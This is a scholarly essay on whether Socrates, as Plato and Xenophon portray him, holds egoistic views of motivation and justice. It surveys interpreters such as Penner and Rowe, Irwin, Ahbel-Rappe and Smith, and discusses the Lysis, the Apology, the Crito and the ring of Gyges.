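The obvious objection to egoism is that people love their children. Penner and Christopher Rowe take up this objection in a commentary on the *Lysis*, a dialogue in which Socrates talks to two boys about friendship. Socrates gets Lysis to agree that his parents love him and want him to be happy. But they don't let him do as he likes. His mother, for example, won't let him touch her wool. Lysis has to conclude that his parents love him only so far as he is wise and therefore useful to them.

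Penner and Rowe, in *Plato's Lysis* (2005), don't believe that Socrates means this. They think he is attacking Lysis's childish idea that happiness is doing whatever one wants. On their interpretation, Socrates thinks that loving someone means wanting them to be wise, because one's own happiness depends on theirs. A father can be both a psychological egoist and a loving parent if he can't be happy unless his son is.

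Vlastos argued that love requires wanting the other person's good as an end in itself, independently of one's own, and criticised Plato for leaving this out. Penner and Rowe reject that requirement as Kantian. They have a point about parents, few of whom could say where their child's happiness stops and their own begins. But there is little direct evidence that Socrates holds their view of love. The reviewer in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* finds only one passage that clearly supports it, the early agreement that Lysis' parents want him to be happy, and Socrates may be stating Lysis' opinion there in order to refute it. The reviewer also suggests that Lysis' mother keeps him away from the wool because he would tangle it.

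Plato's contemporaries might not have been shocked by the harsher conclusion, that parents love their children for what they expect to get from them. Athenian fathers could abandon newborn children, and did so more often with girls, who would need dowries. A father could prosecute a son who neglected him in old age, but only if he had taught the son a trade. The reviewer uses these facts to show that Plato could have believed this conclusion, but they don't show that he did.

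The reviewer's main objection applies even if Penner and Rowe are right about the text. Suppose a bookseller offers a father the last surviving copy of Plato's dialogues in exchange for his only son. If the father loves his son as a means to his own wisdom, and the dialogues would teach him more, he should make the trade. Penner and Rowe would presumably say that no father could really be better off after selling his son. That may be true, but the father's love doesn't guarantee it. On an egoistic account, which applies the benefit premise even to families, he keeps his son because selling him would be bad for himself.

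### Pure and benign egoism

Kraut distinguishes several kinds of egoism in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), including pure and benign egoism. A pure egoist pursues his own good as his only ultimate aim, even when this is bad for other people. Benign egoism combines egoism with the claim that one person's good never conflicts with another's. In *Egoism and Eudaimonia-Maximization in the Nicomachean Ethics* (2004), Erik Wielenberg quotes Kraut as taking egoism to require "choosing the act that maximizes our good", so an egoist can't accept a slightly worse life to give someone else a much better one.

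The benign egoist adds a claim about how people's interests are connected, but he still seeks only his own good. A ruler might govern well because he believes he can't prosper unless his subjects do. If he discovers that one subject's ruin would make him better off, he has no reason left to protect that subject, whose good mattered to him only because it affected his own.

Someone who cared about other people for their own sake might behave exactly as an egoist would while the harmony lasted. Wielenberg argues that Aristotle's virtuous person always chooses what he believes to be best for himself, but doubts that we can say he chooses it *because* it is best for himself. Wielenberg notes that he has known for years that all his actions disturb oxygen molecules, but has never done anything for that reason. We could tell the egoist from the friend only if their interests conflicted with other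 people's, and according to benign egoism they never do. The claim of harmony matters because, where it is true, other people can trust an informed egoist as much as a friend.

The harmony between one's own good and other people's would guarantee them good treatment only if it held in every choice. A merchant may know that honesty usually benefits him and still cheat a customer who is leaving town tomorrow. The harmony would also have to extend to strangers and enemies, whereas Penner and Rowe's account of love covers only people whose happiness already matters to one's own. It would have to exclude ties as well, because egoism gives a ruler no reason to leave a subject in peace if he would be equally well off ruining him. Finally, the ruler would have to know that the harmony holds, since if he believes that his interests conflict with his subjects', he will act on that belief.

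A further difficulty is that people compete for some goods. If a field is part of both the ruler's good and his subject's, their interests conflict. Socrates could avoid this by insisting that wisdom is the only good, since a ruler doesn't become less wise when his subject becomes wiser. Aristotle allows more kinds of goods, and Kraut and Wielenberg disagree about whether he can avoid the conflict. Some Greek cities could vote to expel a citizen, often for ten years, even if he had broken no law. Kraut thinks that a good man who accepts a just expulsion sacrifices some of his own well-being. Wielenberg replies that after the vote the man can only leave justly or cling to power unjustly, and that leaving is better for him because acting justly is part of living well.

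Wielenberg is right that we should compare the options the man has now, rather than his exile and the career he might have had. But his reply succeeds only if just action is worth more to the exile than ten years in politics. A similar defence of Socrates would need an equally generous estimate of what justice is worth to the just person.

### Self-interested without being selfish

Terence Irwin, in *Plato's Moral Theory* (1977), accepts that the theory is self-interested but denies that this makes it objectionably selfish. Hoyos Valdés explains that Irwin separates "moral solipsism" from "moral egocentrism". A solipsist values the virtues only as means to his own good, apart from any benefit or harm to other people. An egocentrist requires only that virtue contribute to some end he values as part of his own good, and that end can be helping someone else. A teacher whose idea of a good life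 includes her students' progress is egocentric in this sense, but we wouldn't usually call her selfish.

Irwin thinks Plato is best read as an egocentrist, although some evidence, including the *Protagoras*, points towards solipsism. Plato's just man doesn't perform just actions to reach an inner calm he could have had without them. A lover who tries to make his beloved more just isn't exploiting him, because he promotes what Plato regards as the beloved's most important interest. Irwin concedes that the relationship is one-sided. Plato compares the lover to a sculptor and the beloved to a statue, and has no ethical account of love between equals.

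He also concedes that Plato assumes justice always benefits the person who receives it, but that Plato recognises no rights that hold even when they go against a person's own interests. This is a serious gap, because an egocentric ruler might sincerely care about his subject's soul, decide that owning land is bad for it, and take the subject's land.

Hoyos Valdés finds Irwin's solution the most satisfactory of the four she surveys, and concludes that Socrates can be self-regarding without being an egoist. But most of the material about love and inner harmony comes from the *Symposium*, the *Phaedrus* and the later books of the *Republic*. Irwin himself distinguishes Plato's views there from those of Socrates, and Hoyos Valdés says she will not pay much attention to the distinction. The distinction matters because Irwin gives the Socrates of the shorter dialogues a more instrumental theory.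 According to Klosko, Irwin's Socrates treats virtue as a craft that produces happiness, much as other crafts produce things distinct from themselves. Concern for others is harder to fit into that theory, unless their good is part of the happiness that virtue produces.

### Egoism as a premise in the *Protagoras*

In a 1980 article, Klosko called egoism a "crucial dialectical move" in the *Protagoras*. Socrates uses it to refute ordinary people, who think that pleasure can overcome a man who knows better. Klosko thinks that they can give up this explanation and still keep the facts they observed, because they are describing only what the man does, while egoism is a thesis about what he intends.

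If the premise belongs to ordinary people, Socrates can use it against them without believing it, and the *Protagoras* would be poor evidence that he is an egoist himself. Hoyos Valdés objects that readings of this kind neglect Socrates' theory as a whole, but this assumes that Socrates has a single theory across the dialogues. Klosko doesn't think he does, but still calls him a psychological egoist in a 1987 article.

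It isn't even clear that ordinary people commit themselves to egoism. At 354b, Socrates mentions painful things, such as military service, that people call good because of their later results. These results include health and wealth, but also the safety of cities. He doesn't say that a soldier values his city's safety only for the pleasure he will get from it, yet the argument needs some such assumption. If a soldier could give up a larger pleasure of his own so that others might have a smaller one, his choice wouldn't show that he had measured badly.

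### The incorrigible criminal

In *The First Socratic Paradox* (1973), George Nakhnikian attacks the *Meno*'s version of the premise. According to Hoyos Valdés, Nakhnikian divides it into two claims. The first is that anyone who knows a thing is bad knows that it harms whoever has it. The second is that nobody wants to have what they know will harm them. Socrates treats the first as a conceptual truth, like the truth that whatever is red is coloured.

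Nakhnikian thinks the first claim is false if "bad" has its ordinary meaning, and tautological if "bad" means "harmful to its possessor". To show that it is false, he considers the corresponding claim about good things. In his example, a court justly punishes a criminal whom nothing can reform. The punishment is good because it deters other people, but it does the criminal no good. So something can be good without benefiting the person who gets it.

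An egoist can accept the tautology. Santas's study of Plato's vocabulary suggests that Socrates and Meno are talking about things that are good or bad *for someone*, and it isn't a fault in an argument to say what its words mean. In that sense, the punishment is good for the citizens it protects and bad for the criminal, so an egoist would expect him to try to escape it. Plato seems to have known about such cases, since in the myth that ends the *Gorgias* (525b–d), Socrates says that punishment no longer helps incurable wrongdoers but does help those who watch them suffer. He expects Archelaus to be one of the incurable, if Polus has told the truth.

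Penner would question Nakhnikian's example. In Penner's view, Socrates thinks that people deserve instruction rather than punishment if they don't see that harming others fails to serve their own greatest good. But Nakhnikian stipulates that his criminal can't be reformed, so Penner would have to show that no such person exists. That is a bold claim, and Socrates doesn't make it in the myth.

If we accept the tautology, the argument depends on the second claim, which Nakhnikian thinks is false. People who know that cigarettes will damage their health still crave them. Penner and Rowe have a reply to such cases. They hold that an appetite such as thirst affects a person's beliefs about what would be good, so a craving might make the next cigarette seem worth the damage. The reviewer of their book objects that being thirsty feels quite different from believing that a drink would be good. The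 reviewer also borrows the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone so worn down by life that he sees what would be good for him but has no motivation to pursue it. This example is harder to answer than the smoker because no rival pleasure distorts the person's judgment.

If everyone seeks only their own good, so does the judge who sentences the criminal, which raises another problem for the egoist. Deterrence may make the judge a little safer, but a bribe from the criminal's family could easily be worth more to him. To explain why a judge who knew his own good would refuse the bribe, an egoist has to say that taking it would harm the judge more than the money could help him.

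## Readings on which the good of others counts for itself

The judge might refuse the bribe because he cares about the people the criminal would rob if freed. An egoist has to explain that care as a means to the judge's own good, or as part of it. Some scholars think nothing in Socrates' ethics calls for such an explanation. They can still accept that everyone wants to be happy.

Sara Ahbel-Rappe, in *Cross-examining happiness* (2010), starts from the ordinary belief that we can benefit people for their own sake, whether or not our happiness depends on it. She argues that Socrates must regard such concern as irrational on Irwin's and Vlastos's readings, and as impossible if he is a psychological egoist. She thinks scholars have mostly assumed that he held these views, with little strong evidence.

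### Whose principle is it?

In *Is Socratic Ethics Egoistic?* (2012), Ahbel-Rappe argues that Socrates only elicits the prudential principle from the people he questions, so the answers of Cleinias, Meno and Polus show their own beliefs. Socrates needs premises they will accept, and Polus, who admires tyrants, readily accepts that people look after themselves.

Raphael Woolf, reviewing Rudebusch's book *Socrates* (2009), suggests that Socrates may be trying to show people that their ideas are confused rather than to establish a moral theory. Woolf notes that at *Protagoras* 352e Rudebusch has Socrates propose to teach the world what being overcome by pleasure really is, but in the Greek Socrates urges Protagoras to *try* to teach people, with Socrates' help. Woolf allows that Socrates arguably sets out a position of his own at times in the *Gorgias*.

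That exception matters, because Polus gives his answers in the *Gorgias*. Socrates later reminds Callicles that he and Polus both thought we should do everything for the sake of good things (499e). He includes himself, as he does in the *Euthydemus* when he asks about "all we human beings", so he seems to accept some version of the desire premise. Ahbel-Rappe's argument works better against the "for us" that Vlastos relies on, since Socrates leaves those words out at 499e.

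Another speaker, Thrasymachus, does insist on asking whom a good thing is good for. When he first breaks into the conversation in the *Republic*, he forbids Socrates to define justice as what is good. Roberts (2024), in *Thrasymachus, the Sight-lover*, argues that he does so because he thinks whatever is good must be good *for someone*, so a definition that doesn't name the beneficiary is ambiguous. If Roberts is right, Plato knew this assumption well enough to give it to one of Socrates' opponents. Vlastos' claim that the assumption was too deeply held for anyone to notice is then harder to believe, though Socrates might still share the assumption.

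### The life described in the *Apology*

Ahbel-Rappe argues that when Socrates explains his own conduct, his criterion is justice. In the *Apology* (28b), he imagines someone asking whether he is ashamed of a way of life that may now get him killed. He replies that a man who is any good should consider only whether his actions are just or unjust. He had already acted on this principle under the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404–403 BCE. When they ordered him and four others to fetch Leon of Salamis for execution, he went home instead of going with the others (32c–d).

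She also relies on how Socrates spent his life. The oracle at Delphi had told his friend Chaerephon that no one was wiser than Socrates. Puzzled, Socrates questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen, and found that they thought they knew important things they did not know. He came to regard these examinations as a service to the god. He tells the jurors that he neglects his own affairs and goes to each of them like a father or an elder brother, urging them to care about virtue. He remarks that his behaviour would make more sense if he charged a fee (31b). He also claims to be defending himself for the jurors' sake, because they will not easily find a replacement (30d–e).

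If all this benefited only other people, it would refute psychological egoism, which allows no exceptions. But Socrates says that discussing virtue every day is the greatest good for a human being (38a), and that questioning the dead in Hades would make him extraordinarily happy (41b–c). He argues against his accuser Meletus that nobody would willingly corrupt his own companions, since they would then harm him. His poverty isn't clearly a sacrifice either, because he thinks money is worth little without virtue.

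The test of justice is also compatible with egoism. An egoist who was certain that injustice always harmed him could ask of every action only whether it was just, without valuing justice for its own sake. Socrates' obedience to the god complicates both readings, since he presents it as a duty in its own right and doesn't derive it from his own happiness or the Athenians'. The *Apology* makes egoism look like a strange description of Socrates, but it doesn't rule out that he thought this life was the best one available to him.

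### A good for everyone

In a conference paper on the phrase "common good" (*koinon agathon*), Ahbel-Rappe discusses two passages in which Socrates gives a reason for philosophising. In the *Charmides*, Critias complains that Socrates only wants to refute him. Socrates answers that he is examining the argument chiefly for his own sake, but perhaps also for his companions', and asks whether it isn't a common good for all human beings that the truth about each thing should become clear (166d). In the *Gorgias*, when Callicles refuses to answer further questions, Socrates again says that it is a common good for everyone that the matter should become clear (505e).

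Ahbel-Rappe argues that "common good" here means what is good for all, not merely what is good for each person separately. She supports this with Plato's use of *koinos* ("common") in the *Republic*. The women of the ideal city are to be common to all the men, and a farmer is to put his produce at the common disposal of his fellow citizens (369e).

The farmer is a poor example for her purpose, because grain that feeds four people feeds each of them separately. A few lines earlier (369c), Socrates also says that people exchange what they produce because each thinks it better *for himself*. Knowledge is a better example, since Socrates loses nothing by sharing it. But an egoist could share it freely for the same reason, and in the *Charmides* Socrates puts his own benefit first.

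Socrates nevertheless offers the benefit to all human beings as a reason for the inquiry. An egoist interpreter has to say that this reason is incomplete, and that Socrates would add, if asked, that he is better off when others know the truth. Ahbel-Rappe can accept the reason as Socrates states it.

### Neutralism

Rudebusch proposes that Socrates is a neutralist, someone who thinks a good life gives people a reason to promote it regardless of whose life it is. He contrasts neutralism with both egoism and altruism. In his view, egoists and altruists both need to know who is asking, because an egoist asks what is good for himself and an altruist asks what is good for others. His example of an egoist is Callicles, and his example of an altruist is Sophie in Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who is willing to degrade herself for others. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill is a neutralist,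 because he cares only about how much good life there is.

A neutralist counts his own good along with everyone else's. If two sick people need the same medicine and one of them would benefit more, that person should have it, even if he is the one deciding. On this reading, when Socrates says that everyone desires the good, he need not mean either "one's own good" or "the good of others".

An argument in the first book of the *Republic* (349–350) suits this reading. Socrates points out that a musician tuning a lyre doesn't try to outdo other musicians, since they all want the same correct tuning. *An attempt to reformulate Rudebusch's version of Plato Republic 1*, a course page at the University of Vermont, explains this as the difference between a maximum and an optimum. Someone who thinks of the good life as a maximum always wants more than he has and more than others have, while someone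 who thinks of it as an optimum wants the right amount and no more, just as further tuning only spoils a guitar that is already in tune. The right tuning is the same whoever owns the guitar, and if living well is like that, it need not matter whose life goes well.

But a musician can know how to tune every guitar in the city and still want to tune only his own. Socrates also argues in the same book that a ruler, as a ruler, looks after his subjects' advantage, much as a doctor looks after the patient's. Good men therefore need a reason to rule, and they do it to avoid the penalty for refusing, which is being ruled by someone worse. In a city of good men, he adds, everyone who understood that rulers serve their subjects would prefer being benefited by someone else to having the trouble of benefiting others (347d). This preference is hard for a neutralist to explain. Someone will have the trouble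 in either case, so a neutralist should not mind whether it is himself or an equally capable neighbour. Socrates may be exaggerating to unsettle Thrasymachus, but the remark fits egoism better than neutralism.

Lloyd Gerson reaches a related position from Plato's metaphysics. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of *Plato's moral realism* (2026), Gerson's 2023 book rejects the prudential readings of Penner and Rowe because they cannot explain why injustice would be bad for a tyrant who succeeds and never regrets it. Gerson thinks that a person who knows the Idea of the Good, which the *Republic* makes the source of everything else's goodness, also knows that it is identical to his own good. For that person, "good" and "good for me" would always apply to the same things. This would explain why someone who knows what is good also wants it, which neutralism leaves unexplained.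 But the explanation relies on a theory that Socrates doesn't present in the shorter dialogues, and Gerson can apply it to them only because he rejects the usual view that Plato's thought developed.

### Morrison and Weiss

Donald Morrison's *Happiness, Rationality, and Egoism in Plato's Socrates* (2003) argues that Plato's Socrates is not committed to psychological egoism. The first step of the derivation, that people desire *only* what they take to be good for them, requires egoism. Without it, everyone might still want their own happiness. They might even never knowingly act against it, but Socrates would then have to explain why concern for a brother, for example, never leads anyone to do so.

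In her 2006 book, Weiss disputes what kind of claim the first step is, reading the paradoxes as replies to the sophists and not as a theory of what moves people to act. She therefore keeps a version of the benefit premise, that wrongdoing doesn't bring happiness, but gives up the psychology that was supposed to explain why people who know this would act on it. This weakens the argument more than Morrison's change does. If Socrates has no theory of motivation, a man could know that keeping the gold will make him miserable and keep it anyway, so the moral thesis would no longer follow.

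In a later article, *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice*, Weiss argues that the true account of justice in the *Republic* is in the first book, where justice concerns how we treat others, not in the fourth, where it is an inner order of the soul. This would strengthen Ahbel-Rappe's argument from the *Apology*, because someone who asks only whether an action is just would then be asking about other people. But Weiss also discusses Socrates' claim that even a gang of thieves needs some justice among its members. She points out that this justice makes the gang better at wronging everyone else without making it just.

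### Why good conduct cannot decide the question

In *Egoism and other-regarding behavior in Socrates' final days*, Nicholas Smith argues that critics of the egoistic reading bear the burden of proof. They must find a text that plainly shows Socrates recommending that someone help others in a way that really harms his own interests. Without one, Smith thinks, the many passages in which Socrates explains action by self-interest are enough to justify the egoistic reading. The paper appears in Chame, Morrison and Napolitano Valditara's collection *Eudaimonia socratica e cura dell'altro* (2021).

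Examples of Socrates helping people don't show whether he values their good for itself. He believes that treating others well is, at least generally, good for the person who does it, and anyone who believes that will behave much the same whether he is an egoist or cares about others for their own sake. So both readings predict that Socrates will question strangers, refuse to arrest Leon and encourage his friends to be just. Passages where he mentions only the other person's benefit don't help much either, since people seldom give all their reasons.

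Even an unpleasant duty may not be a sacrifice. Smith gives the example of parents who supervised their children's lessons during pandemic school closures. Many would have preferred to do something else, and the work may not have made them happier, but neglecting a miserable child might have made a loving parent even more miserable. Choosing the least bad option is consistent with pursuing one's own happiness.

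Smith is right about conduct, but his test is unfair to the other side. If Socrates thinks that just action always benefits the agent, he cannot consistently describe a just action as a real sacrifice, however much he cares about other people. Smith notes that such a case would violate principles Socrates defends in the *Crito*. We should therefore expect no such case on either reading, so its absence cannot support egoism.

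A text could decide between the readings if it separated concern for one's own good from concern for the good of others. Socrates might say what a just man should do if justice did not benefit him. He might also recommend helping someone when it makes no difference to the helper's own good, which egoism gives no reason to do. By contrast, a passage in which he approved of dropping a friend who was no longer useful would be strong evidence for egoism.

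The end of the *Apology* comes close to the second kind of text. Socrates asks the jurors who condemned him to trouble his sons, as he has troubled the Athenians, if his sons grow up caring more about money than virtue (41e). He has just said that death may be like a dreamless sleep. If it is, he will gain nothing from his sons' improvement, yet he wants it. The simplest explanation is that he wants his sons to be good men, though an egoist can reply that the hope comforts him now, or that he counts his sons' good as part of his own.

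### The refusal to escape

Socrates' choice to die when he could have escaped looks like the greatest sacrifice he could make, so Smith examines it closely. In the *Crito*, his old friend Crito visits him in prison and offers to get him out. Crito and several other friends will pay to bribe the guards and any informers, and Crito's friends in Thessaly will look after Socrates.

Crito appeals largely to other people's interests. He says that he will lose an irreplaceable friend, and that people will think he cared more about his money than about saving Socrates. Socrates' sons will grow up as orphans, and a man should either not have children or see their upbringing through. Crito accuses Socrates of choosing the easiest way out (45d), and if he is right, Socrates is selfish for staying.

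Socrates replies that they must consider only whether escaping is just. He reminds Crito that they have long agreed never to do wrong, even in return for a wrong, and that injustice damages the soul as disease damages the body. He then imagines the Laws of Athens arguing that by escaping he would break his agreement with the city, wrong it as a son might wrong a parent, and gain nothing. Smith concludes that Socrates doesn't sacrifice himself, because he can either live with a damaged soul or die with a sound one, and he thinks dying with a sound soul is better for him.

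Smith also defends Socrates against the charge of selfishness. If Socrates escapes, his friends risk exile or the loss of their property. Taking his sons to Thessaly would make them foreigners. If he left them in Athens, his friends would look after them, as they surely will if he dies (54a). So Smith concludes that Socrates doesn't neglect anyone in pursuing his own good.

This part of Smith's case is less secure. Socrates has the Laws give these answers about his friends and sons, and some scholars, including Weiss, think their speech is meant to persuade Crito and doesn't state Socrates' own view. Smith disagrees and sets that reading aside. But his argument that Socrates makes no sacrifice doesn't depend on the speech, because Socrates and Crito agree about the soul before the Laws begin to speak.

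Near the end, the Laws tell Socrates not to value his children, his life, or anything else above justice, so that he will have a defence to offer the rulers in Hades (54b). Putting justice first fits Ahbel-Rappe's claim that justice is his test, but the defence in Hades gives him a self-interested reason to apply it. The *Crito* therefore leaves the dispute much as Smith found it, though critics of egoism lose their most obvious example.

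Xenophon gives these readings even less support here. His Socrates expects old age to bring only decline and prefers to die before it does. His friends will miss him, but they won't have to remember him failing.

### Xenophon on friends and mothers

Xenophon otherwise supports the critics more than one might expect. Morrison thinks that Plato's Socrates is not a psychological egoist, but reluctantly concludes that Xenophon's is. The main evidence is a sentence in the *Memorabilia* (3.9.4), which Hugh Tredennick and Robin Waterfield translate as saying that everyone chooses, from the courses open to him, "the one which he supposes to be most expedient". French and Italian translators add that it is expedient *for the person choosing*.

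Jones and Sharma (2018), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in Xenophon's Memorabilia 3.9.4–5*, deny that this passage states egoism. In it, someone asks Socrates about people who know what they should do but do the opposite. Jones and Sharma think these people, whom scholars often take to be weak-willed, are self-indulgent and so pursue pleasure without inner conflict. They resemble the man who knows that keeping the gold is unjust and thinks he will gain by it. Socrates refuses to call such people wise because they separate their own interests from what they should do.

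Jones and Sharma argue that if this passage doesn't establish egoism, we have no reason to read egoism into other passages. In the *Memorabilia* (2.2.5), Socrates describes a mother who looks after her baby day and night, though she has received nothing from the child and doesn't know whether she will ever be thanked. She may be repaid in the end, so this isn't a case of known sacrifice. But Socrates doesn't mention her own good, so an egoist interpreter has to supply it.

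In a chapter of Chame and colleagues' collection, Jones and Sharma add a conversation about friendship (2.6). Critobulus, Crito's son, wants good friends but has noticed that prominent men envy and fight one another. Socrates replies that truly good people don't, because they want honours and possessions only in moderation. Good people want as many capable allies as they can get, whereas people who seek power to steal want as few partners as possible because they must share the proceeds.

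Socrates offers to recommend Critobulus to such people, provided he can truthfully say that Critobulus is as proud of his friends' achievements as of his own, is just as pleased when good things come to them, and never tires of finding ways to help them. Jones and Sharma think it would be hard to describe concern for others more strongly without mentioning self-sacrifice. They don't claim that self-interest disappears, since Critobulus also expects to benefit from his friends.

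This is good evidence that Xenophon's Socrates recognised concern for friends as a motive. It is weaker evidence about justice, because Socrates also wants to say that Critobulus gives his enemies more trouble than they give him. Jones and Sharma take this to mean defending friends against attack. Louis-André Dorion, an editor of the *Memorabilia*, sees the conversation as expressing the traditional rule of helping friends and harming enemies. If Dorion is right, Critobulus could be devoted to his friends and still keep an enemy's gold, much as Weiss's thieves are fair to one another but rob everyone else.

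### If the desire premise includes others

If the critics are right, Socrates thinks that people can want others to do well for those others' sake. The man with the gold may then return it because losing it would hurt the owner, even if he could keep it undetected and be richer. Socrates' account of why he returns it would no longer rest entirely on the benefit premise, which Santas thinks is false. Socrates could also explain some thefts by the thief's ignorance of what he is doing to his victim, as well as of what he is doing to himself.

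How much this helps moral intellectualism depends on how the two kinds of concern are related. Jones and Sharma think that Xenophon's Socrates recognises both as separate motives. If they could conflict, a man might know what was good for him and for the owner and still choose either course. Jones and Sharma compare this to a doctor using her medical knowledge to harm a rival she hates. They think Socrates answers this problem by arguing that one's own good and other people's require the same actions, so he still needs something like the benefit premise. Ahbel-Rappe allows that people in general may tend to be self-interested. The original derivation would be unchanged for anyone who is entirely self-interested.

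Neutralism avoids the conflict by measuring everyone's good on a single scale, so a person who knows which action does the most good has nothing else to weigh against it. But that action may not be just. If the owner of the gold is rich and hardly needs it, and the man's brother will die without a ransom, a neutralist may well decide to keep the gold. The man who wants to save his brother already cares about him for his own sake. To return the gold, he would also have to care about the owner and think the owner's right to it matters more than the good it could do elsewhere.

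## Why wronging others is said to harm the wrongdoer

A man who has someone else's gold and cares nothing for the owner still has a reason to return it if keeping it would leave him worse off, and Socrates thinks it always would. In some of Plato's arguments for this claim, the harm comes from other people, who retaliate against the wrongdoer, stop cooperating with him or refuse to be his friends. In others, wrongdoing harms his soul even if nobody responds.

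### Bad neighbours

Meletus, who prosecuted Socrates, insisted that Socrates corrupted the young men of Athens voluntarily. In Plato's *Apology* (25c–26a), Socrates responds by getting him to agree that bad people do some evil to those near them, that good people do them some good, and that nobody would rather be harmed than helped by his associates. If Socrates made a companion bad, he would therefore be "in danger of getting some harm from him" (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914). Even a fool would know this, so Socrates either doesn't corrupt the young or does so involuntarily. If he does so involuntarily, Meletus should have taken him aside and taught him instead of bringing him to court.

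Socrates claims only a "danger" of harm, which is too weak for the benefit premise because that premise has to hold every time. He also leaves out whatever the corrupter gains. A man who trains boys to steal for him runs some risk of losing his own purse, but he gets a share of what they steal from others, and the boys may be loyal to him.

The argument covers only wrongs that make other people worse, and theft doesn't obviously do that. *Socratic Eudaimonism and Natural Value* (Reshotko, 2012) extends it to theft using the first book of the *Republic* (335b–c), where Socrates says that harming people makes them worse in the excellence proper to human beings, which is justice. This seems true of some victims at most. A man who loses his savings to a thief may turn to cheating, but he may instead stay honest and buy a better lock. The thief has more reason to worry about revenge, which even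 a decent victim might want.

Reshotko also answers the thief who plans to stay away from his victim. The victim, now more unjust, may go on to harm other people, whom the thief won't recognise and can't easily avoid. If he tries to avoid them, he cuts himself off from society and has fewer good choices. This is the best defence of the argument from the *Apology*, and it shows that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer in ways a careless thief would miss. But this harm is spread across the whole city, so if a theft makes its victim slightly more likely to cheat somebody, the thief will probably not be the person cheated.

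### Thieves and friends

Thrasymachus says that the best city, being completely unjust, will enslave other cities. Socrates asks him (*Republic* 351c–352a) whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could get anything done together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits they couldn't. Socrates argues that injustice makes people hate and fight each other. Thieves who succeed must therefore have some justice among them, and people with none could not act together.

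Linda Napolitano Valditara, introducing Chame and colleagues' collection, argues that Thrasymachus' ruler isn't the strongest man, because his injustice would prevent him from working with anyone, even on a crime. This is a good objection to someone who admires *complete* injustice, but the ruler can easily limit his injustice to certain people. He can pay his guards on time, keep his promises to his ministers, and still take the field of a subject who is neither. As Weiss noticed, fairness inside a gang makes it better at robbing outsiders.

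Not every thief has a reason to be fair to the others, either. The gang falls apart if everyone cheats, but one thief who hides a purse before they divide the loot ends up with more. Taylor finds the same problem in every attempt to base justice on the benefits of cooperation. He compares the sacrifices that justice requires to the subscription for a mutual security club. People have good reason to want the club, and to pay if the other members would otherwise throw them out, but most of us can sometimes get away with not paying. Taylor adds that calling this unfair doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to give a self-interested reason for being fair.

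In Plato's *Gorgias* (507e, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates tells Callicles that a man who never restrains his desires leads the life of a robber. No human being or god can be fond of such a man, Socrates says, because he can't share anything with anyone, and friendship requires sharing. He adds that wise men believe friendship, order and justice hold heaven and earth together, and that Callicles has missed this because he neglects geometry.

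The argument works best against Callicles' own ideal, a man who takes whatever he wants from anybody. It is weaker against someone who robs a stranger once a year, since he can still share a great deal with his friends. Socrates later describes a friendship between unjust people (510b–e). A savage despot would fear a much better man and despise a much worse one, but he could be friends with someone who praises and blames the same things and is willing to obey him. This friend will have great power, and nobody will wrong him with impunity. Socrates objects that the friend will ruin his soul by imitating his master, which is a different kind of harm from having no friends.

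Stefano Pone, in a chapter of Chame and colleagues' collection, discusses a more cunning tyrant. In Xenophon's *Hiero*, the poet Simonides advises the unhappy ruler Hiero to reward deserving subjects himself, let others punish rebels, and send his guards to help subjects in danger. Pone thinks that any friendship Hiero won this way would rest on deception. He may be right, but the deception is no reason to expect the subjects to withhold their friendship.

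### When retaliation is enough

Polus judges wrongdoing entirely by what happens to the wrongdoer afterwards. Socrates asks him to imagine a man in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm, who can kill anyone there he chooses (469d–470a). Polus doesn't envy this man, but only because the man is certain to be punished. He envies a despot, who can kill people without worrying about punishment.

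A simple inequality describes this way of thinking. Let *g* be what a wrong is worth to the agent, *p* the chance that someone retaliates, and *h* what the retaliation would cost him. If he has nothing else to fear, the wrong fails to pay only when

*p* × *h* > *g*.

Suppose a farmer can gain land worth 100 drachmas by moving a boundary stone. If the neighbour finds out, he will burn down the farmer's barn, which is worth 500.

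| Situation | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | Average result for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour often checks the boundary | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | Loses 50 |
| The neighbour seldom checks it | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | Gains 50 |
| Nobody could ever tell | 0 | 500 | 0 | Gains 100 |
| The neighbour will certainly notice but can do almost nothing | 1 | 10 | 10 | Gains 90 |

With a barn at stake, the farmer breaks even when *p* is 0.2. Below that he does better by moving the stone, and as *p* approaches zero he keeps nearly the whole gain, however valuable his barn is. The same happens as *h* approaches zero, even if the neighbour is certain to retaliate. The ruler who could take a subject's field without provoking a revolt or having to answer for it starts in this position. The same reasoning applies to losing friends or partners, since the farmer loses them only if they learn what he did and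 care about it.

Socrates might object to measuring gains and losses in drachmas, since he concludes in the *Euthydemus* that wealth is in itself indifferent. In that case the farmer gains nothing good by moving the stone, but he also loses nothing good when his barn burns down, so retaliation is no threat to him. Socrates often talks as if he accepts this. In Plato's *Crito* (44d, trans. Fowler 1914), he says that the many can't do a man the greatest evils, because they can't make him wise or foolish. Taylor cites two places in the *Apology* where Socrates claims that a good man cannot be harmed, though Taylor thinks it goes too far to take the claim literally. If we take it literally, it is hard to see why a good man should fear bad neighbours, unless they might make him bad too.

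### The ring of Gyges

At the start of the second book of the *Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon take up Thrasymachus' case with a story about an ancestor of Gyges the Lydian, a shepherd who served the king of Lydia (359d–360b). After a storm and an earthquake, the ground opened where the shepherd was grazing his flock. He climbed down and found a hollow bronze horse containing a huge corpse with a gold ring, which he took. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he noticed that turning the setting of the ring towards himself made him invisible. He got himself sent to the palace as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

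Glaucon imagines giving a just man and an unjust man each a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He says that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked, and that people who knew of someone refusing to do so would think him a great fool, though they would praise him in public for fear of being wronged themselves. This prediction may be false, but even if it is true, people with rings might be making a mistake, so Socrates has to deny only that they would be better off.

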